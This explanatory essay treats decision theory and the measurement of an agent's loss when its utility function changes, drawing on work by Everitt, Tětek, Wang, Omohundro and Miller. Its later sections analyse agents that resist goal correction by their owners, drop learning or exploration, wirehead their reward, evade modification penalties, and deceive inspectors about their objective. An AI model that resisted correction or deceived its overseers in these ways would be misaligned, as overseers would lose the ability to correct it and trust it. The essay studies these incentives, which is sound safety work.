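# Measuring loss when an agent's utility function changes

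## Utility functions, expected value and loss

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. A loss is a shortfall in utility. For example, if a machine's only objective is to make paperclips, its utility can be the number it makes. If it could make 100 but makes 80, its loss is 20. Both figures come from the same utility function, so one can be subtracted from the other.

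The arithmetic is harder when the machine's objective changes, for instance from making paperclips to making staples. Such changes are a practical concern in the study of agents that can alter themselves. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) note that, in principle, people could modify the circuitry of their own brains and a physical agent with versatile enough actuators could reprogram its own source code. Measuring the loss from a change of objective first requires exact definitions of what the numbers in the paperclip sum mean and what "could make" refers to when an agent acts for a long time and under uncertainty.

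### Preferences over lotteries

Suppose an observer knows only that the machine ranks 100 paperclips above 80, and 80 above none. (For a machine, "ranks" and "prefers" are shorthand for what it would choose.) The observer can't assume that utility equals the number of paperclips, because any three numbers in the right order represent this ranking, such as 100, 80 and 0 or 100, 99 and 0. The loss from getting 80 paperclips instead of 100 is 20 with the first set of numbers and 1 with the second. Utilities that represent only a ranking are called *ordinal*, and they don't determine how expected values compare either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two lotteries, each offering even odds of two prospects. If the prospects have ordinal utilities of 2 and 4 in the first lottery and 0 and 5 in the second, the expected values are 3 and 2.5.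 Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four prospects in the same order but raises the second lottery's expected value to 5, which is higher than the first's.

An agent's choices between gambles give information about the distances between its utilities. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the machine can choose between 80 paperclips for certain and a lottery that yields 100 with probability p and none otherwise. If it is indifferent when p is 0.8, then 80 lies four-fifths of the way up a utility scale from none to 100, and the number of paperclips can serve as the utility. A second machine, whose utility is the square root of that number, would be indifferent at about 0.89. By stopping at 80, the first machine loses 20 per cent of the distance between none and 100, and the second loses only 11 per cent. Both want as many paperclips as possible, so the difference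 in loss comes only from their attitudes to risk.

Frank Ramsey suggested this way of measuring in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theorem on it in 1944. The theorem assumes that an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries, satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then for any C, a lottery that gives B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B.

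Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function represents them through expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Bonanno (2015), an open-access game theory textbook, gives a proof that also shows how to construct the function. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome in between and some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Any lottery's outcomes can then be replaced, one at a time, with their equivalent gambles, and by independence the agent is indifferent to every replacement. The result is a single gamble between the best and the worst, in which the chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher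 chance of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by expected utility. For m outcomes, m − 1 questions about the agent's preferences are enough to construct the function.

Philosophers and economists have disputed all four axioms. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different. The Stanford entry gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A well-known defence of transitivity is that an agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, then B for C, then pay a little to trade C for A, ending with what it had at the start and less money. Critics of continuity ask what chance of death anyone would accept for a gain of $10, and defenders reply that people cross busy streets to pick up a $10 bill.

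The most famous objection, which the French economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953, is to independence. In one version, a draw picks one of 100 numbered tickets. The first option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The second pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100, and nothing on ticket 1. Many people take the certain $2,400. In a second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and the other tickets pay as before. Many of the same people now prefer the second option, a 33% chance of $2,500, to the first, a 34% chance of $2,400. This switch violates independence, because within each choice tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options and so should not affect which one people prefer.

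If the dollar amounts fully describe the outcomes, someone with these preferences has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and a loss in the sense used here has no definite size. This problem does not arise for the paperclip machine. The converse of the theorem also holds, so an agent built to maximise the expected value of a given function satisfies all four axioms.

### What rescaling changes and what it leaves alone

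The choice of 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst was a convention. The utilities can be rescaled by a *positive affine transformation*, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, the expected utility of every lottery undergoes the same transformation, so the lotteries keep the same ranking and the agent's preferences do not change.

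Conversely, if two functions represent the same preferences over lotteries, one is a positive affine transformation of the other. Bonanno proves this by rescaling both functions so that each gives 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. If the rescaled functions gave some other outcome different values, say 0.7 and 0.6, then an agent with the first function would be indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst, while an agent with the second would strictly prefer the gamble. This contradicts the assumption that the functions represent the same preferences. The rescaled functions must therefore be identical, so the originals can differ only in their unit and zero point.

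Temperature scales also allow a free choice of zero point and unit. A Fahrenheit reading is 1.8 times the Celsius reading plus 32. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a rise of 10 degrees Celsius or 18 degrees Fahrenheit, and warming from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is a rise of 20 or 36. The second rise is twice the first on both scales. But the ratio of two temperatures depends on the scale, since 20 degrees is twice 10 in Celsius, while the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

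Rescaling the paperclip machine's utility from u to 3u + 7 changes the attainable 100 to 307, the actual 80 to 247, and the loss of 20 to 60. If the machine makes 90 paperclips on another run, its loss is 10 on the old scale and 30 on the new. On both scales, the first loss is twice the second. Subtracting one utility from another cancels the 7, and dividing one loss by another cancels the 3.

The percentage of the best possible utility that an agent achieves depends on the scale. The machine achieved 80 per cent on the original scale and 247 out of 307, or 80.5 per cent, on the new one. Adding a larger constant would bring the figure arbitrarily close to 100. Dividing the loss by the gap between the best and worst outcomes gives a percentage that rescaling does not change. If the worst outcome is no paperclips, the loss is 20 out of 100 on the original scale and 60 out of 300 on the new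 one, which is a fifth in both cases. More generally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, options have utility only relative to other options. A loss of 20 is therefore informative only when compared with other losses and gains under the same utility function, because each function has its own unit.

### An agent acting over time

The 100 paperclips were a single outcome at the end of a single run. We need a richer description for an agent that acts repeatedly and learns from what it observes. Everitt and colleagues use a standard model from the theory of reinforcement learning, which Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) adopt from them in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. At each time step the agent performs an action and the environment responds with a percept, which is what the agent observes. The sequence of actions and percepts so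 far is the *history*. A *policy* is a function that takes a history and picks the next action. A *belief* is a function that takes a history and an action and gives a probability to each percept that might follow. Together, the policy and the belief determine the probability of every possible future.

The utility function in this model takes a history and returns a number between 0 and 1 at each step. For the paperclip machine, the number could be the day's output as a share of the factory's capacity. Tětek and colleagues point out that any utility with constant bounds can be rescaled to fit this range.

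If the agent never stops, the plain sum of its utilities may be infinite, and infinite totals are hard to compare. A *discount factor*, here g, avoids this. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies utility once for every step by which it lies in the future. With g at 0.9, a unit of utility ten steps away counts for about 0.35. Tětek and colleagues choose this exponential form because it is the only discounting rule that stays the same over time and keeps the agent's preferences consistent from one date to the next. The *value* of a policy at a given history is then the expected discounted sum of utility from that point on:

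V = E[u₀ + g·u₁ + g²·u₂ + …]

Here E is the expectation under the belief, and the subscripts count steps from the present. Value is highest when utility is 1 at every step, which gives 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g). This upper bound on the value of any policy is 10 when g is 0.9 and 100 when g is 0.99.

### Loss as a difference between two values

From any history onwards, some policy has the highest value, and Everitt and colleagues call a policy optimal if it attains this maximum at every history. The loss at a history h is the best obtainable value minus the value that the agent's own policy obtains:

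loss(h) = V*(h) − V(h)

Tětek and colleagues use this difference between attainable and attained value, at a time the analyst chooses, as a proxy for how badly an agent's behaviour has diverged from its original goals.

Suppose the factory could run at full capacity for ever and the machine runs it at 80 per cent. With g at 0.9, the best obtainable value is 10, the machine's value is 8, and the loss is 2. With g at 0.99, these become 100, 80 and 20. The machine behaves the same way in both cases, so raw losses for different discount factors are not comparable. Tětek and colleagues therefore advise reading a loss relative to the maximum value. Rescaling works as before. If 3u + 7 replaces u at every step and g is 0.9, the values of 10 and 8 become 100 and 94, and the loss of 2 becomes 6.

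The size of this kind of loss depends on the time step from which it is measured. Suppose the machine runs at full capacity for ten steps and then stops for good. Measured from step 11, the loss is 10, the maximum possible. Measured from step 1, it is only 3.5, because the lost value lies ten or more steps ahead and is discounted. Tětek and colleagues measure from the later step and do not discount for the steps already past, because a designer may care about long-run performance and have included the discount factor only to make the problem tractable.

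The date also determines which alternatives count, because V* ranges over the policies available from the history h. Earlier mistakes therefore don't add to the loss. A machine that has burnt down half its factory has zero loss from then on if it makes the best possible use of the other half. Loss also depends on the belief used to compute it. An agent that wrongly thinks one of its production lines is broken may leave it idle and compute a loss of zero, while an observer with the correct belief computes a positive loss. Any comparison of two values must use the same history, belief and discount factor.

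The loss must also use the same utility function throughout, which is easy to overlook because the notation above omits it. Written in full, the loss is V*ᵤ(h) − Vᵤ(h), with the same u in both terms. The loss can therefore never be negative, because V*ᵤ(h) is the value of the best policy under u. Using the same u also makes the added constant cancel and gives the result in a single unit.

Suppose that at step 11 someone changes the machine's objective from paperclips to staples, and that it then makes staples at full capacity. With g at 0.9, the best obtainable value in paperclips at that step is 10. The value obtained in staples is also 10, so the difference is 0, even though the machine will never make another paperclip. Because the two terms now use different utility functions, it is unclear what, if anything, the difference measures.

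## Changes in degree: losses measured with the objective held fixed

An agent can get worse at pursuing its objective without any change in the objective. The paperclip machine might choose worse actions, hold less accurate beliefs about its factory, or lose some of its capacity to learn. All the resulting losses are measured in units of the same utility function. A small fault can cause a far larger loss, especially in agents that can modify themselves.

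### Choices that fall slightly short of the best

Everitt and colleagues proved that being able to self-modify does not harm an agent that always makes the best choice by its current utility function. Tětek and colleagues ask what happens when the agent's choices are only nearly the best. They call an agent an *e-optimiser* at a history h if its choice there leads to a value at most e below the highest obtainable, or loss(h) ≤ e in the notation used earlier.

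At each choice in the model, the agent picks both an action in the world, such as running the factory for a day, and the policy that will make the next choice. If it picks a policy other than its current one, it modifies itself. An e-optimiser may therefore pick a next policy that is worse than its current one, as long as the total loss, measured from the moment of choice, is no more than e.

With a discount factor g of 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. An agent with e = 0.01 initially loses at most a thousandth of this, but Theorem 7 of Tětek and colleagues allows the loss to grow exponentially over time.

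### How a small shortfall grows

Let d be the expected shortfall at step t, meaning the extra value the agent would obtain from then on if it went back to the policy it started with. Now imagine a second agent that behaves in exactly the same way up to step t and then does go back. Seen from step t, the second agent does better by d. Seen from step 1, this gain lies t − 1 steps ahead, so it counts for only gᵗ⁻¹ × d. The first agent's opening choice therefore fell short of the best by at least that amount. Since the agent was an e-optimiser at the start, the amount cannot exceed e:

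gᵗ⁻¹ × d ≤ e, and so d ≤ e / gᵗ⁻¹

The shortfall also cannot exceed the highest possible value, 1/(1 − g). Theorem 7 combines the two limits:

d ≤ min(e / gᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − g))

The same reasoning works if the second agent switches to the best policy at step t instead of the original one.

With e at 0.01 and g at 0.9, the first limit grows by a ninth at every step, or about tenfold every 22 steps. It rises from 9.42 at step 66 to 10.47 at step 67, which is above the maximum of 10, so from step 67 onwards the theorem does not rule out the agent losing everything.

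An example from Tětek and colleagues shows that losses can come close to this bound. Adapted to the paperclip factory, the example has a numbered series of policies, each of which appoints the next. Policies 1 to 66 run the factory at full capacity, and all later ones leave it idle. At step 67 the machine stops for good and its loss is 10. At step 1 this loss is 66 steps away and is discounted to 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, so the machine's first choice is within the permitted 0.01.

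| Step | Bound from Theorem 7 | Loss of the machine that stops at step 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

If an engineer restored policy 1 at step 67, the machine would work for another 66 steps, and its loss would drop from 10 to 0.0096. More generally, Tětek and colleagues show that restoring the original policy loses at most e wherever that policy is still an e-optimiser, and may recover far more.

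A machine that could not change its policy would run policy 1 for ever and lose nothing. But the damage can also occur without self-modification, because a policy takes the whole history as its input, so a single fixed policy could count the days and stop on day 67. Tětek and colleagues' contrast between agents with and without self-modification relies on requiring those without it to be e-optimisers at every history. A policy that stops on day 67 would violate this requirement well before that day. Policy 1 meets the requirement at every history, but it starts a chain of successors that ends in a policy that violates it.

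Heavier discounting speeds up the deterioration. With g at 0.99, an agent that starts with the same relative shortfall (0.1 out of a possible 100) could not lose everything until step 689. Discounted back to step 1, the loss never exceeds e however long the agent runs, so the growth matters only to a designer who cares about step 67 as much as step 1.

### What the worst case assumes

The definition of an e-optimiser leaves open which of the nearly best options the agent takes. In the example for Theorem 7, it takes the most damaging ones, so the theorem is no reason to expect that an e-optimiser will appoint ruinous successors. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would perform this badly. They expect a model with random errors to need a significantly different analysis, but suspect that losses would grow similarly under a range of realistic models.

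The bound is also an average over possible histories, so the loss in an unlikely history can reach its maximum almost at once. To adapt an example from the same paper, suppose the machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a warning light on the first day, and it appoints a successor that will shut the factory for good if the light comes on. When the light does come on, the loss at step 2 is 10. Measured from step 1, the shutdown is a loss of 9, which adds only 0.009 to the average once it is multiplied by its probability.

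The setting is harsh because the agent is assumed to run for ever, with the ability to switch policies at any step and nobody to correct it. Tětek and colleagues argue that over a long time even a limited ability to self-modify might amount to an almost unlimited one. Their model omits corrigibility, the ability of human operators to correct a system's goals or behaviour. An operator who inspected the paperclip machine every 20 steps and restored policy 1 would prevent the shutdown.

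The derivation also assumes modification-independence, which means that neither the agent's utility nor the environment's response depends on whether the agent has modified itself. Without this assumption, returning to the original policy at step t might not restore the original value. An agent whose utility function penalised self-modification would fall outside the theorem and might have a reason to keep its policy.

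### Inaccurate beliefs

Suppose instead that the machine always makes the choice it believes to be best, but its beliefs are slightly wrong. Tětek and colleagues reuse e for the size of this error. The probability the machine assigns to any set of possible next percepts differs from the correct one by at most e.

With e at 0.01, the future the machine expects and the one that actually unfolds can be paired so that they agree for k steps with a probability of at least 0.99ᵏ. Because utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, the machine misjudges its expected utility k steps ahead by at most 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Discounting these errors and adding them up gives the most by which it can misjudge the value of any policy:

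1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e)) = 10 − 9.17 = 0.83

In the worst case, the machine overrates the policy it chooses by 0.83 and underrates the best policy by the same amount, so its loss is at most twice that, or about 1.65, which is the bound in Theorem 11.

This bound is the same at every step t. The machine adopts a successor only if it estimates that the change causes no loss, and its estimate of any policy's value is never off by more than 0.83, so self-modification does not increase the worst-case loss.

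The example that Tětek and colleagues use to test the bound also translates into paperclips. Suppose the factory can run its press in two ways. One is safe, while the other has a 2 per cent chance at each step of wrecking the press and ending production for good. The machine believes that both carry a 1 per cent risk, so it may use the dangerous one every time. Its value is then 8.47 instead of 10, a loss of 1.53. The loss stays at 1.53 for as long as the press survives. Once the press is wrecked, the loss is zero, because no policy can produce anything.

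Errors with random signs do less harm, but they still do some. Tětek and colleagues construct an environment in which random-sign errors of the same size cause an expected loss of about 0.11.

At step 1 the bound is 1.65 for inaccurate beliefs and 0.01 for inaccurate choices, but comparing these figures means little because the bound for beliefs assumes an error of 0.01 in probability and the bound for choices assumes a shortfall of 0.01 in value. The bound for choices grows, however, and overtakes the bound for beliefs at step 50. For a machine with both faults, the bound is the sum of the two. Tětek and colleagues also find bounds that do not grow for agents with slightly wrong utility functions or discount factors.

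### Losing the capacity to learn

An agent may also lose the ability to adapt to new conditions while still performing as well as before. Suppose two machines both run at full capacity until step 11, when the factory's wire supplier changes and the old settings no longer work. The first machine learns the new settings at once, but the second can no longer learn and runs at half capacity from then on. With g at 0.9, the second machine's loss is 5 at step 11. Its loss is already 1.74 at step 1, even though the two machines produce the same output through step 10.

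In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) study how self-modification could cause such a loss. Their agent learns from examples to make predictions, as the paperclip machine might learn to predict which coils of wire will jam the press. The agent can edit its rule for updating on new examples, the range of prediction rules it can represent, its architecture, the computing substrate and memory it runs on, and its procedure for selecting and approving edits. Wang and colleagues analyse edits to one component at a time and hold the other four fixed.

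The utility function used to choose edits also stays fixed. Unlike the discounted sum used so far, it scores the learner's current state on limited evidence, for instance by how well its predictions fit the examples it has seen. The agent makes an edit whenever it can prove that the edit raises this score at once. The goal of learning, however, is a low expected error on new examples. Wang and colleagues use the term *utility–learning tension* for the mismatch between the score used to choose edits and the conditions that learning requires.

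They illustrate the mismatch with a learner that classifies points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. Raising the polynomial's degree never worsens the best fit to the examples seen so far and often improves it. But a polynomial of degree n can reproduce any pattern of answers on n + 1 points, so a perfect fit to only n + 1 examples gives no evidence about the next one. The *VC dimension* of a family of prediction rules is the largest number of points on which the family can reproduce every pattern. For polynomials of degree n, it is n + 1.

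The main theorem concerns the family of all prediction rules that the agent could reach through its edits. If this family has a finite VC dimension, some number of examples is enough to bring the agent close to the best rule in the family with high probability, whatever source the examples come from. If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every source. An agent that raises the degree whenever doing so improves its score, with no upper limit, can end up in the second situation.

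Reducing memory can have the same effect even if the range of prediction rules doesn't change. Suppose the machine has to find the coil weight, in whole grams, above which the press jams. This problem is easy, with a VC dimension of 1. But a learner with only N possible memory states can store at most N answers, and the possible weights have no upper limit. Wang and colleagues show that such a learner has no general guarantee of success, however many coils it sees.

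An agent that loses the theorem's guarantee may still learn well in practice, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern deep learning often does far better than worst-case theory predicts. Their proof that an agent will actually keep enlarging its range of rules covers only utility functions that explicitly reward a larger range, and it assumes that suitable edits are always available. For other utility functions, such growth is a danger because nothing rules it out. They propose accepting an edit only if it improves accuracy on separate data by a set margin and keeps the reachable family within a fixed limit. This remedy fails if the agent can also edit the rule that enforces it.

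The experimental evidence is slight. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, trained a small model on an artificial classification task and kept the range of prediction rules fixed. They stopped training one version when the sum of its update steps reached 2.40 and continued the other to 5.76. Test accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The gap between the error measures on test and training data rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but the reported uncertainties, 0.034 and 0.037, are larger than the rise.

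They then gave both versions the same limited corrective training and measured the improvement on held-out data. The gain was 0.0050 for the version that had stopped early and 0.0044 for the other, a drop of 11.8 per cent, again with uncertainties several times larger than the difference. Wang and colleagues present the study as a toy illustration and do not claim that it validates their argument for large systems. The results fit the idea that a system can become harder to correct while its visible performance holds steady, but they are too noisy to establish it.

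In Tětek and colleagues' terms, an agent that gives up its capacity to learn for a better score today is making an inaccurate choice. If it judged edits by the discounted sum of its future utility, it would count the coils it will misjudge later. With heavy discounting, though, a loss of learning that matters only in the distant future could lower that sum by less than e, and an e-optimiser might accept it.

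All of these losses are well defined, from the 0.0096 at step 1 to the loss of 10 when the machine stops at step 67 and loses everything it could still have obtained. The paperclip function can measure even total failure because it scores an idle factory as well as a busy one. The size of a loss therefore does not distinguish a change in degree from a change of utility function. Even a slight revision of the objective introduces a second utility function, and we then have to specify which function we are using to measure the loss.

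## How an agent's present utility function judges its own replacement

If someone changes the paperclip machine's objective to staples at step 11, the paperclip function still assigns a value to the result. That value is 0 if the future contains only staples, so the machine loses the full 10 it could still have obtained. The calculation requires only a history and a function that scores histories, so the answer is the same whether or not any machine still acts on that function.

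Under *current-utility evaluation*, an agent judges every future by the utility function it has now, including futures in which it no longer has that function. This matters most before the change, when a machine that can alter itself may have to decide, while it still wants paperclips, whether to become a machine that wants staples. If its paperclip function could not evaluate that future, the machine would have no reason to refuse.

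### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The best-known argument that capable agents would refuse changes to their utility functions comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them, and one of the several he describes is to protect the utility function from modification.

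If a system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however engineers have built the system, it may consider changing its own software or hardware. Such a change affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm permanently improves its performance, while an altered goal can permanently spoil it. The system compares these futures before it changes anything, so it judges them by its current goal. A future in which it pursues a different goal will usually score badly. As Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, an agent best serves its own utility function by continuing to maximise it, "not some other utility".

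The argument holds even if the agent is not fond of its goals and does not value staying the same. It predicts what the agent would choose, but does not establish whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

In Omohundro's example, an agent loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Judged by the agent's original utility function, this change can be worse than switching the agent off, because an idle agent leaves existing books alone. The paperclip function used so far doesn't distinguish between shutdown and a changed goal, since an idle factory and a staple factory both score 0. It would if it counted all the paperclips in existence and the staple factory melted them down to make staples.

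Omohundro also expects such a system to state its goals explicitly. Engineers may leave a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, where a later modification could alter it by accident. A system that expects to be modified therefore has a reason to make clear which goals the changes should serve.

Omohundro names three exceptions, all arising because the utility function has a physical form in the world. An agent's utility might depend directly on that form, for example if its utility is the length of time that its stored utility function has the value zero. If storing the function takes a lot of memory, the agent might delete parts that it never expects to use. He considers both cases unlikely in practice. In the third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might add a desire for retribution to its utility function and reveal it to an opponent, so that the opponent believes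 its threats.

### Three ways of valuing a modified future

Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and looked for the conditions under which it fails. In their model of utility modification, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the agent's utility function for the next step. An agent that wants to keep its objective selects the function it already has.

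Choosing its next utility function gives an agent a great deal of control over its later behaviour. In the standard model without self-modification, any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action follows that policy and 0 otherwise. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overstate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any step, because an agent that refrains from harmful modifications with this much freedom will also refrain with less.

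To compare designs, Everitt and colleagues define an agent's performance as the expected discounted sum of utility under its *initial* function. They compute the expectation over the futures that would actually occur, accounting for every modification. The standard therefore stays fixed when the agent's objective changes. For this purpose, they assume that the initial function correctly describes what the designers want.

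The main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits each move as a string and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The agent's initial utility function returns the latest reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

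Whether the agent would use this command depends on how it values the future. Let u be its present utility function and P its present policy. Let u′ be the function it selects for the next step and P′ the policy that will then choose its actions. Everitt and colleagues consider three ways to value an action:

hedonistic: E[u′ + g·V(P)]

ignorant: E[u + g·V(P)]

realistic: E[u + g·V(P′)]

The first term in each formula is the utility of the current step, and V is the value of all later steps, computed by the same rule. A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it selects at that step. An ignorant agent scores all steps with its present function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it has just replaced that policy. A realistic agent also scores all steps with its present function but predicts the actions its modified self would take.

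Suppose the unmodified chess agent gets a utility of 0.6 per step by its original function. After the modification, every move is equally good by its new function, so it plays carelessly and gets only 0.1 per step by the original one. With g = 0.9, a constant utility of c per step has a value of 10c. The following values count from the first step at which the modified agent chooses the moves.

| Valuation | Function that scores the future | Policy assumed to act | Value if unmodified | Value if modified |
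|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever the agent then has | Present | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Actual later policy | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the modification, the ignorant agent is indifferent, and the realistic agent refuses. All three would face the same future if they used the command. They disagree because the hedonistic agent changes its standard and the ignorant agent makes a false prediction.

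If the best value the agent could obtain is 6, the modification causes a loss of 5, measured by the original utility function. Measured one step earlier, when the agent makes the choice, the loss is 4.5.

### Why each agent chooses as it does

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each kind of agent. In Theorem 14, they show that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to select the constant function 1 at every step. The proof uses the upper bound on value, which is 10 here and which a policy that always selects this function reaches whatever happens in the world. The result still holds if the formula's assumption about the later policy is replaced with a correct prediction, because the constant function gives 1 to every possible future.

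The theorem does not determine how the agent behaves after the change. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

Theorem 15 can be shown with two policies that differ only in the modification they make at a particular history. The ignorant agent predicts the same later actions in both cases, because it assumes that its present policy continues. Given modification-independence, it therefore expects the same futures with the same scores, and assigns both policies the same value. As a result, it has no incentive either to damage itself or to avoid damage. Everitt and colleagues expect this fault in agents whose designers assume that the agent is separate from the world and that its actions can never affect its own workings.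 An agent that knows what a modification would do can still make this mistake if its value function ignores that knowledge.

By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by its initial utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function. To prove this, suppose the agent's current policy acts optimally and the agent is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. The agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability, so this mistake lowers the successor's expected value. Keeping the initial policy would be strictly better, so an agent that acts optimally would not choose the successor. Its next policy must therefore also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

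Everitt and colleagues state the theorem for changes of policy, but it also covers changes of utility function, because a realistic agent values a new utility function only for the behaviour it leads to. The chess agent would foresee that a version of itself with a constant utility function would win fewer games, so it would keep its current one.

The theorem doesn't rule out all self-modification. The agent may adopt a different policy that does equally well by the initial utility function, and the new policy may contain bad instructions for histories that should never occur. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard established only that some optimal policy makes no modifications. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy makes only harmless ones, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, so it doesn't rule out the harmful modifications they can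 make by accident.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological". They measure performance by the initial utility function over the futures that really occur, which is what a realistic agent maximises. The result is useful mainly because it shows that Omohundro's argument works only if an agent predicts the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function.

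### When an objective values its replacement

The hedonistic comparison of 10 with 6 mixes two utility functions, since the 10 comes from the constant function and the 6 from the chess function. The apparent gain of 4 has the same flaw as subtracting a value in staples from a value in paperclips. A hedonistic agent measures utility by its success at whatever goal it has at the time, so it sees no loss in switching from paperclips to staples if the machine can make staples as efficiently. The claim that an objective cannot value its replacement is correct on this understanding of utility, because the agent would use the staple function, not the paperclip function, to score a future in which it wants staples.

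A utility function defined over histories of the world also covers histories in which that function is replaced. It assigns a number to a history in which the agent comes to want staples, just as it does to one in which the factory burns down. The agent values the replacement by its consequences, in this case the paperclips that the factory will no longer make, so the function needs no term for the replacement itself.

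A designer could add a penalty for self-modification, but Everitt and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary and could discourage useful modifications, such as those that speed up computation and leave behaviour almost unchanged. It may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only those. Omohundro doubts that such a penalty would work, because a system averse to changing its own code could build a separate agent to run the improved code, or add a software layer on top of its code and make its changes there.

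What an agent protects also depends on what its utility function takes as input. The chess agent's initial utility is the reward it receives from the chess program. Theorem 16 implies that a realistic agent would not replace this function with a constant, but it does not rule out tampering with the program. If the agent could make the program send a reward of 1 after every move, its original function would give that future the maximum score, since it measures only rewards. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of tampering with evidence or reward *wireheading* and distinguish it from self-modification. Omohundro makes a similar point about a robot that counts its chess wins in an internal register. If its utility is the number in the register, it can increase the number directly. He recommends defining utility by what the designer wants to happen in the world.

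### A wrong objective is protected too

This calculation protects a bad objective as well as a good one. Suppose the factory's owner wanted staples all along and entered "paperclips" by mistake. When the owner tries to correct the machine at step 11, the correction is a loss of 10 by the machine's present utility function, the same as sabotage would be, so a realistic machine has the same reason to resist both. Everitt and colleagues list this failure of corrigibility among the limits of their result. Stuart Armstrong's indifference method tries to remove the incentive to resist by compensating the agent for the change.

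Learning can create a similar problem. Designers who can't write down the right objective might let the agent learn it from experience. If the learning works by changing the initial utility function, a realistic agent would modify itself to stop learning, since each change would direct its later behaviour towards something other than what it values now.

An agent may need to try apparently inferior actions to find out whether its model of the world is wrong. Designers can build in a rule that makes it explore in this way, but such rules typically lower expected utility under the agent's present beliefs, so a realistic agent may remove them. The harm comes from the beliefs the agent uses to predict consequences, and can occur even if its utility function is exactly right.

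The theorem by Everitt and colleagues assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and they leave agents that must learn this to later work. The theorem also requires the agent's initial policy to be optimal. Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent whose choices are only slightly worse than optimal may eventually modify itself into one that loses all the utility it could have obtained.

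### When the present objective favours a change

An agent that uses its current utility function to judge a possible replacement does not always keep the current one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, start from the same criterion as Omohundro. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to thumbtacks would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and the answer will usually be its old goal. But switching can lead to more paperclips when other agents can see its utility function and treat it accordingly.

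Suppose inspectors can read the paperclip machine's utility function and will close the factory unless the function gives equal weight to staples. If the machine keeps its function, the future is worth 0 by that function. If it accepts the revision and splits its capacity equally between the two products, it makes paperclips at half capacity. With g at 0.9, this future is worth 5 by the original function, so the machine should accept.

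A machine that values paperclips can sometimes get more of them by changing its utility function, even though it might seem able to get the same result by behaving like the revised machine while keeping its original function. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain who holds a gun to the agent's head, reads its utility function with a scanner and demands a different one. Changing the function is then part of the best behaviour, because the villain responds to the function as well as to what the agent does.

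These cases do not refute Theorem 16, because they drop its assumption of modification-independence. The inspectors respond to the machine's choice of utility function, whereas the environment in Everitt and colleagues' model cannot.

Deception could have an even higher value under the original function. If the machine could keep its objective and persuade the inspectors that it had changed, the value would be 10. If the inspectors would close the factory on discovering the trick, deception is the better choice only when its chance of success is above one half. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to anticipate this and demand evidence that is hard to fake. They also consider a hidden mechanism that would restore the old function later. The modified agent would not want its old function restored, so it would spend resources searching its own code for such a mechanism.

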